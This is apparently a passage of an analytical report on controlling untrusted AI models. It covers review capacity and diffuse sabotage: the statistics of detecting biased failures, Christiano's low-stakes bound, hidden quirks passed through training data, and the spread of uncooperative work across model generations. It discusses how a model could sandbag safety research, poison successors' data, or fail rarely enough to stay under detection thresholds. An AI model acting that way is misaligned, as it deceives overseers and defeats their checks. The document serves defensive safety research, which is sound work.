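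The study covers one company, which had embraced AI and put no limit on spending for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains and less strain. It also measures review rather than how long people take to do tasks themselves. But it gives little reason to expect staff to keep up as a model's output grows. He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human. Companies could make that decision by sorting changes by stakes.

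A company can estimate how many people the trusted side will need. If the 4,886 tasks in the earlier example arrive over a year and each takes a person four hours, they require about 19,500 hours, or 11 to 12 full-time staff. Using auto mode's fast filter as the judge would raise this to about 200 staff. If the company's tasks then tripled, as the number of pull requests did here, the company would need three times as many people to keep the same rule. Asking existing staff to work faster would be a poor substitute for adding people, given how many dangerous commands tired reviewers let through.

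### How people and models assign work

Managers may also ask a language model to decide which tasks need a person. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work in human-AI task allocation* (Collins, Mieczkowski et al., 2026) compared how 800 people and 21 language models, each playing a manager, assigned projects to a human or an AI worker. The manager knew how accurate each worker was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work. For 600 of the people, and in a second set of trials for the models, the project also had a label of low, medium or high stakes.

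Managers gave up some accuracy to give workers more enjoyable tasks, but they gave up less as the stakes rose. At low stakes, about 3 points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy, and at high stakes it took about 6. If the AI was 10 points more accurate on a high-stakes project, the average manager would prefer the human only if the human enjoyed the project about 61 points more than their usual work, on a scale that ended at 100.

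All 21 models also gave accuracy more weight as the stakes rose, and most shifted much more than people did. At high stakes, no amount of enjoyment on the scale would outweigh a five-point difference in accuracy for 11 of the models. Of the ten models whose reasoning the researchers could measure, nine reasoned for less time on high-stakes projects than on low-stakes ones.

It is normally sensible to give the most important project to the most accurate worker, but if that worker is a company's untrusted model, the model would get the tasks that the proposal withholds from it. Collins and colleagues did not test whether managers would consider sabotage, because they told the managers nothing about whether the AI was trustworthy. A company that uses a model to assign work would have to state explicitly whether the AI worker is trustworthy.

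The participants were Americans recruited online, not practising managers, and they received accuracy figures that a real company would often lack. Still, the study points to a problem that the expected-loss rule leaves out. If AI takes over the work that people enjoy and they are left to check its output, good staff may quit, which would reduce trusted capacity when more is needed.

### When trusted workers depend on untrusted output

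Suppose the AI company follows the rule and has an employee edit the permissions list. To save time, she asks the untrusted model for a summary of who still needs access. The summary includes a contractor who left last month, and she carefully enters his name, so the untrusted model's output determines the result of a high-stakes task even though a human did it.

The stakes of writing the summary were as high as those of the list unless she checked each name against another record, although the task looked low-stakes because the summary itself could not change anything. It is also easier to check what a summary includes than to notice what it leaves out. If the summary had left out that a shared account could open the server, nothing on the page would have prompted her to look for it.

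Relying on the untrusted model's work for critical tasks weakens the case for concentrating spending on those tasks. Suppose 0.1% of tasks are critical, and each uses 20 pieces of work from the untrusted model that the trusted side can't easily check. If critical tasks don't share any of this work, 2.1% of all tasks now need the expensive treatment, and the total bill triples instead of rising by 10%.

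Code creates a longer-lasting dependence. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied were labeled as AI-written. Even when staff there do a sensitive job by hand, they probably use tools and systems that are increasingly AI-written. Barrett and colleagues describe how a model in use today could weaken a company's safety systems, on purpose or because people come to rely on it too much, and so create openings for a later model. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

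A trusted model can be trained on data from an untrusted one. Prasanna and colleagues started with 14 models that each had a hidden quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and trained a new student model on each one's answers to general chat requests. Many of the students picked up the quirks and would describe them when asked. Removing every answer that a grader had flagged as displaying a quirk made no significant difference to how often this happened. A company therefore can't make an untrusted model's output safe for training a trusted model just by deleting anything suspicious.

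The effect was much weaker when the student and teacher had different base models. This may be a reason to choose a trusted model from a different family. However, the students in that test were also much smaller, and the test measured only whether a student admitted to its quirk.

A company can reduce these dependencies by giving trusted workers the original records instead of summaries, or by having the older model write the summaries. It can also track which tools and training data came from the untrusted model. These measures work best for critical steps that need only a few facts. The employee editing the permissions list can ask each team who still works there, and a clerk releasing a payment can compare the invoice with the order. But the safety experiment depends on code, test questions and logs from thousands of runs. If the staff rebuilt all of these, they would be doing the experiment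 without the untrusted model's help.

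## Whether many small acts of sabotage add up to serious harm

A company that keeps every high-stakes task away from its untrusted model still gives it a great many low-stakes ones. The proposal assumes that failures on these tasks add up to little harm. That depends mainly on whether the failures push toward the same outcome and whether anyone corrects them before later work builds on them.

### How small errors add up

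Suppose a company asks its model for 10,000 estimates of how long jobs will take, and each estimate is randomly a day too high or a day too low. Most of these errors cancel out. The typical total error grows with the square root of the number of estimates, so it is about 100 days. Now suppose the model also adds a tenth of a day to every estimate. Nobody would notice this in a single estimate, but over 10,000 estimates it adds up to 1,000 days, ten times the typical total from the random errors.

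If each of a model's estimates has an independent random error of about one day, and the model also shades each one by 0.1 day in the same direction, then after n estimates the random errors total about √n days and the shading totals 0.1n days. The two are equal at 100 estimates. After a million, the random errors total about 1,000 days and the shading 100,000. A bias too small to matter on any one task can therefore make up most of the total error if the model does enough tasks.

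Random errors cancel out only if they can go in either direction, as when an overestimate offsets an underestimate. Losses such as deleted files accumulate instead. If 1% of 10,000 tasks fail by accident and each failure costs $100, the company loses about $10,000, just as it would if the same failures were deliberate. A saboteur can still do more damage by choosing failures that further a single goal.

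### Whether current models err at random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is systematic and how much is random. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times. They counted an error as bias if the model kept choosing the same wrong answer, and as variance if its answers scattered. Total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and they call the variance's share of it "error-incoherence". This share is 0 when a model always fails in the same way and 1 when its failures have no pattern.

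Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error was random. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They expect that when advanced AI fails at complex work, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

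If so, diffuse harm would be less of a worry, because scattered errors are the most likely to cancel. But a high random share doesn't show that the systematic part is harmless. In the time-estimate example, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 1, so the error-incoherence is 99%, meaning the model's errors are almost entirely random. Yet when the errors are added up over 10,000 tasks, nearly all of the total comes from the bias.

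*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an online essay, raises the related objection that a very capable model could make tiny, nearly all random errors and still coherently pursue goals that people would oppose. A reply from the researchers' side accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. It suggested calling the property "cross-sample error-consistency" and noted that they had not studied whether a model's errors within a single run resemble each other. Similarity within a run matters a great deal for a long research task, where one run may contain hundreds of choices.

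The study could also overstate the danger of errors. It measures bias separately for each question, so a model that always guesses too high on one question and too low on another has a large bias on both. Over many tasks, those errors would cancel just as random ones do. Researchers would have to test whether errors on different tasks are in the same direction to find out whether they accumulate.

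Also, the link between long reasoning and inconsistency might come from the questions rather than the models. Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer attempts were less consistent despite similar accuracy. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can.

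The study is mildly reassuring about the unintentional errors of these models, all of which are well behind today's best. It gives a company little evidence about a model that deliberately biases its work in one direction, because such a model could be as erratic as any other on everything unrelated to its goal.

### Why copies of a model may err together

A company's 100 analysts have different training, habits and interests. If the company replaces them with 100 copies of one model, every copy has the same weights, so whatever leads one copy to underrate a certain risk will probably lead the others to underrate it too.

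Even a slight tendency for errors to go in the same direction can make their total much larger. If 10,000 independent errors are each equally likely to be +1 or -1, the typical size of their total is 100. If every pair of errors instead has a correlation of just 0.01, the typical size is about 1,005, ten times as large. The effect is this large because there are so many pairs of tasks, yet hardly anyone could detect such a correlation in a small sample.

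Asking several copies of a model the same question reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, but the bias stayed the same. Having copies vote on each answer therefore removes errors that would mostly have cancelled out anyway, while the systematic errors remain and add up.

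Using a different model may help less than it seems. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Acts of deliberate sabotage could be even more alike, since copies of a model could share a hidden aim.

### Christiano's low-stakes condition

In 2021 Paul Christiano stated mathematically what it would mean for small failures to add up to little. He imagined an AI making a long series of decisions while its developer keeps retraining it on the results. In a low-stakes setting, the total loss compared with an aligned model should stay within

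O(ρk√T).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | The most that choosing one output instead of another could change the outcome at a single decision, if the model were aligned from then on |
| k | The number of decisions that pass before the developer can train the model on a given decision and use the retrained version |
| T | The total number of decisions |
| O(…) | At most some fixed multiple of what is in the brackets |

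Suppose the fixed multiple is one, a bad decision can cost at most $10, and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the bound is 10 × 100 × 1,000, or $1 million, compared with $10 million if every decision were as bad as possible. Over four million decisions, the bound is $2 million, so the most the average decision can lose falls from $1 to 50 cents.

A steady bias makes losses grow in proportion to T, so even a small one will eventually break a bound that grows with √T. For the bound to hold, retraining has to remove any such bias. In the example of the time estimates, someone would have to notice that the jobs were finishing early and train the model to stop overestimating.

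This requires the developer to keep retraining the model while it is in use, quickly enough that nothing irreversible happens first. The bound is not very informative unless ρk, the damage the model could do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake. The model must also be unable to corrupt its own training or quickly seize resources.

Many companies can't meet the retraining requirement. Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 tasks a day and its supplier retrains the model every two months, so k is 600,000. If the fixed multiple in the bound is one, the bound is lower than the worst possible loss only once T is greater than k², which would take almost 100,000 years. Actual losses could be far smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

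The condition also requires an objective that measures the true value of each decision. Christiano acknowledged that nobody can calculate this exactly, because the best decision may depend on facts that emerge years later. He would accept a model that does as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what people can know at the time. The mathematical guarantee also covers only a class of simple learning problems that doesn't include neural networks, though he thought it reasonable to expect something similar for them.

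Sabotage spread across many small acts mainly threatens the objective. Retraining can't remove a bias that the graders don't notice, such as a habit of choosing the weaker of two programs that pass the same tests.

Christiano described a low-stakes world with so many safeguards that any large change would have to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still cause enormous trouble there, because things could gradually get worse without people understanding any of the pieces. He did not claim that such a setting would be safe without a good objective.

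The UK AI Security Institute's debate-based safety case, by Buhl and colleagues, is meant to meet both requirements for an AI research agent. It rests on four claims: the agent has become good at the debate game, being good at the game makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use because training continues, and the setting can tolerate some errors. Debate provides the objective, since a second AI has a reason to point out flaws that a human judge would miss.

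The last claim is needed because "mostly honest" allows some dishonest answers. If 1% of an agent's answers to 1,000 research questions are dishonest, the developer has ten false results. These may do little harm if they are scattered among minor questions that other people will revisit, but if all ten concern the safety of one training method, they could decide whether the developer adopts it. Limiting the share of dishonest answers is therefore not enough unless the developer also knows that they can't be concentrated on one decision.

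### Where small harms could compound

Small harms are most dangerous where later work builds on earlier work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a workshop with 20 experts, describes several such places inside an AI company. It warns that automated AI development could compromise later systems in ways that are hard to notice and reverse.

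Small acts of sabotage add up most clearly in safety research. Clymer and colleagues suggest that agents could falsify the results of critical experiments or put bugs in code to delay progress. The delay may be harder to detect, since research often goes slowly for innocent reasons. Suppose better tools and findings would normally make a safety team 3% more productive each month, and sabotage reduces this to 2%. After three years, the team would be about 30% less productive than it would have been without sabotage. If the company's other research continues at full speed, its models will become too advanced for it to test adequately.

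Security weaknesses can combine. Suppose an attacker needs three separate weaknesses to get from a public website to a company's most sensitive server. Ten minor weaknesses make 120 possible sets of three, and 20 make 1,140, more than nine times as many. Most of those sets wouldn't work in practice, but someone who rated each weakness on its own would miss how quickly the danger grows.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a similar point about society as a whole. He argues that different harms from AI, such as disinformation and cyber attacks, could interact and do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. He considers this plausible enough to study but not inevitable, and he is not writing about sabotage. Still, if harms can interact this way, adding up each one separately can underestimate the total, much as it would for harmless pieces that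 combine within a single project.

A model that writes training data can pass its faults on to its successors. Clymer and colleagues describe agents embedding unwanted goals or dangerous knowledge in large volumes of such data. Prasanna and colleagues found that deleting the suspicious data may not undo this. A model that evaluates other models could cause a related problem by failing to report their bad behaviour. The company would then train on misleading grades, and the objective in Christiano's condition would be corrupt.

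The combined effect of slightly biased advice is harder to assess. Suppose thousands of employees ask a model whether a piece of work needs a second reviewer, and its answers lean slightly towards no. Each answer is defensible, but after a year the company may have far fewer checks than anybody decided it should have. But staff also use their own judgement and may ignore much of the advice, so it is unclear how much the bias would affect what they do.

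### How Anthropic rates the risk

Anthropic calls the spread-out form of this threat "diffuse sandbagging", where sandbagging means deliberately working below one's ability. METR's review lists the eight pathways to catastrophe in Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the first is diffuse sandbagging on safety-relevant research. The report treats targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoning the training data of future models as two separate pathways. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* describes the danger in that report as quiet cumulative actions rather than dramatic failures.

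Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates diffuse sandbagging separately. It considers catastrophic harm from such sandbagging "likely to be mitigated" if the cause is misalignment that the company already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. For pervasive, undiscovered misalignment, it rates catastrophic harm of all kinds as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic considers severe misalignment of this kind very unlikely.

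These phrases are hard to use in the expected-loss rule because they aren't numbers. If "likely" meant 80% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the chance that mitigation fails would double from 20% to 40%. The final risk would then depend heavily on the probability assigned to "very unlikely".

The argument for the more favourable rating also seems thin. Anthropic makes it in less than a page, after about six pages on other reversible threats, although it assesses the individual pathways again later. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's reconstruction of the report's reasoning, adds that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect. This weakens any argument based on the misbehaviour the company has seen.

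The overall risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings also rose, from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders have so far done little to test the August rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they describe their review as relatively lightweight and relied only on the report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

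### Seven trials in a meta-analysis

One human example of how a small amount of suspect research can affect a conclusion comes from medicine. Hospitals used hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid given through a drip, to restore blood volume in critically ill patients. *Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury* (Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues, 2013) combined 38 trials that compared it with other fluids. Seven of the trials came from Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist. Journals had retracted his later research because of scientific misconduct.

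| | All trials | Without Boldt's seven |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with data on deaths | 10,880 | 10,290 |
| Risk of death relative to other fluids | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.00 to 1.14 | 1.02 to 1.17 |

A relative risk of 1.00 would mean that starch made no difference. With Boldt's trials included, the confidence interval just touched 1.00, so the evidence of harm was inconclusive. Without them, starch was associated with a statistically significant increase in deaths, and Zarychanski and colleagues concluded that its use for this purpose was not warranted. The University of York's review centre, CRD, judged that conclusion reliable in *Hydroxyethyl starch more harm than good*.

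Boldt's trials included only 590 patients, 5.4% of the total, and barely changed the estimate. But they obscured the harm because the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. The same could happen with an AI company's safety experiment if the evidence for and against releasing a model was closely balanced.

Nobody has shown that these seven trials were false. MDedge reports that they had not been retracted because Boldt published them before 1999, the cutoff for the misconduct investigation. 2 Minute Medicine's *Fluid replacement with hydroxyethyl starch increases risk of mortality* reports that the seven trials alone gave a relative risk of 0.91, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.12. Honestly conducted small trials could easily have produced that result.

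It is also hard to say how much Boldt's work affected treatment. *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* describes his case as apparently influencing the controversy over starch, but also reports that many people attribute starch's wide use to successful marketing by its manufacturers.

Boldt's results could not move the estimate far because other researchers had run 28 trials with data on deaths. A company that gives most of its experiments to one model doesn't have that protection. If results like Boldt's had carried half the weight in the meta-analysis, the combined relative risk would have been about 1.00, which would have shown no apparent harm.

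### Why the harm might stay small

Diffuse sabotage probably wouldn't usually do much damage, because most office work doesn't build on earlier work the way research does. If a model formats 10,000 reports slightly badly, the thousandth does no more harm than the first, and someone fixes most of them within the week.

People also redo work for ordinary reasons. Programmers rewrite old code, new employees question old assumptions, and researchers often repeat a surprising experiment before relying on it. For its sabotage to last, a model would have to keep these efforts from exposing or undoing it, without knowing which parts people would revisit. But this protection weakens if the company gives the rewriting and the repeat experiments to the same model, as it might well do to save money.

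Small acts of sabotage may also be a poor way to achieve a large effect. Slowing a research field or steering a company's decisions takes consistent effort over months, while staff, customers and competitors push in other directions. A model whose aims change with context would struggle to sustain that effort, and nobody has shown that a current model can do so outside an experiment.

The most hopeful argument is that repeated sabotage leaves a statistical trace. A single bad choice may look like an honest mistake, but thousands should raise the failure rate or show a suspicious bias. This is true in principle, but its practical value depends on how many tasks someone would have to check.

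### How many checks it takes to find a trace

Suppose an honest model fails 5% of tasks of a certain kind and a saboteur fails 6%. To detect the difference under the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), a company has to check about 8,150 tasks from the suspect model and as many from a comparison group. At 80% power, it would still miss the sabotage one time in five.

| Failure rate to distinguish from 5% | Checked tasks needed in each group |
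|---|---|
| 10% | 430 |
| 7% | 2,200 |
| 6% | 8,150 |
| 5.5% | 31,200 |
| 5.1% | 753,000 |

Halving the difference in failure rates roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it, so a model could escape notice by sabotaging tasks less often. At an extra failure rate of 0.1 percentage points, it would still spoil 1,000 tasks in every million.

If each check took a person ten minutes, the 16,300 checks for the 6% case would take about 2,700 hours, or more than a year and a half of one employee's time. A large company could spare that. Automated tests could do the checks overnight, but sabotage was already least likely to succeed in work that such tests can judge well. Detecting sabotage is much harder in safety experiments, which may take days to check. With 200 experiments in each group, the company could reliably detect a rise from 5% only if the rate reached about 13%.

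Failure rates are also hard to interpret because nobody knows how often the suspect model would fail if it were honest. Suppose an older, trusted model fails at 5% of tasks through lack of ability, while the new model would honestly fail at 4% and sabotages another 1%. The two rates are identical, so no number of checks will reveal a difference. A higher failure rate wouldn't prove sabotage either, since the new model may just be worse at those tasks.

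A company can do better by checking whether the errors favor one direction. In the earlier example, each estimate has a random error of about a day and a deliberate error of a tenth of a day. Checking about 785 estimates would be enough to detect the deliberate error, far fewer than the 10,000 over which the harm accumulates. If the company doesn't know which direction to look for, it could test 100 possible directions, with a stricter standard to avoid false alarms, and would still need only about 1,870 estimates.

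This is a strong argument against diffuse sabotage of forecasts, prices and other work where the right answer eventually becomes known. It is much weaker for advice or research plans, where people can't measure the error in each piece. A list of 100 research directions might also leave out the one that matters.

Investigators can also find a pattern of bad work through records rather than statistics. The 2011 joint statement by journal editors on Boldt, which CRD cites, concerned trials he had conducted without ethics board approval. Investigators could establish the lack of approval from records without proving that any particular result was false. Logs of what a model read, changed and ignored might serve a similar purpose, provided the model can't alter them.

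### Whether correction keeps up with spread

If sabotage affects the next generation of models, checks have to find and remove bad work faster than it leads to more. In 2026, EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, built a mathematical model of this process that divides the AI work used to build future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work, which includes careless work as well as sabotage, is work that a thorough later audit would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to produce more of the same in later systems.

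A simplified version shows the main idea. Suppose that in each generation 6% of cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative work, which is about the rate that EleutherAI's figures imply. All existing uncooperative work also reproduces itself, and the company turns a fixed share of the total back into cooperative work. If u is the uncooperative share and r is the share corrected, the next generation's uncooperative share is

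(1 − r) × [0.06(1 − u) + u].

This settles at a level that depends on r:

| Share corrected each generation | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 1.5% |

If the company never corrects it, even a small amount of new uncooperative behavior in each generation accumulates until it dominates. Steady correction stops the uncooperative share from growing. The company doesn't have to find every bad act, but it does have to correct a large enough share in every generation.

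In the full version, the uncooperative share changes over time. AI systems become harder to observe as they grow, and uncooperative work helps to hide more uncooperative work. Observing a problem reduces the spread only if people then fix it. Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, the uncooperative share starts at 5%, passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary.

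About three times as much monitoring would keep the share below 10%. Fixing known problems about six times as fast would also do this, but even extremely fast fixing can't bring the share below about 8%, because people can fix only what they have observed. For a company that uses an untrusted model, this suggests spending more on finding bad work before spending more on repairing it.

The result is very sensitive to its assumptions. Halving the leak would also keep the share below 10%, and EleutherAI considers a leak that small well within its range of uncertainty. The central case assumes that all the misbehaviour developers now observe can reproduce itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that this isn't true today, but expects it to become more nearly true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour can reproduce itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%. The 25% figure is therefore much too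 uncertain to use as a forecast, but it is a reason to measure how misbehaviour passes from one model to the next.

The calculation could also underestimate the risk, which EleutherAI warns would be greater if some kinds of uncooperative work spread much better than others. It also leaves out cases where people correct good work by mistake, so it understates the drawbacks of checking.

Observed misbehaviour is a useful but unreliable warning. EleutherAI ran its calculation many times with different assumptions, and 35% of the runs ended well. That share was 60% among runs where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour caught up with human labour, and 29% among runs where it was higher. But for every good run there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good run's rate, so a company can't use a low rate to prove that it is on a safe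 path.

EleutherAI recommends keeping old models and records of their work so that auditors can re-examine them with better methods. A company could then discover how much its earlier checks had missed, though only after the fact. EleutherAI also suggests using older, better-proven models for AI development in particular. A trusted model would then do the work where small harms compound most, even when each task looks low-stakes, but the company would progress more slowly.
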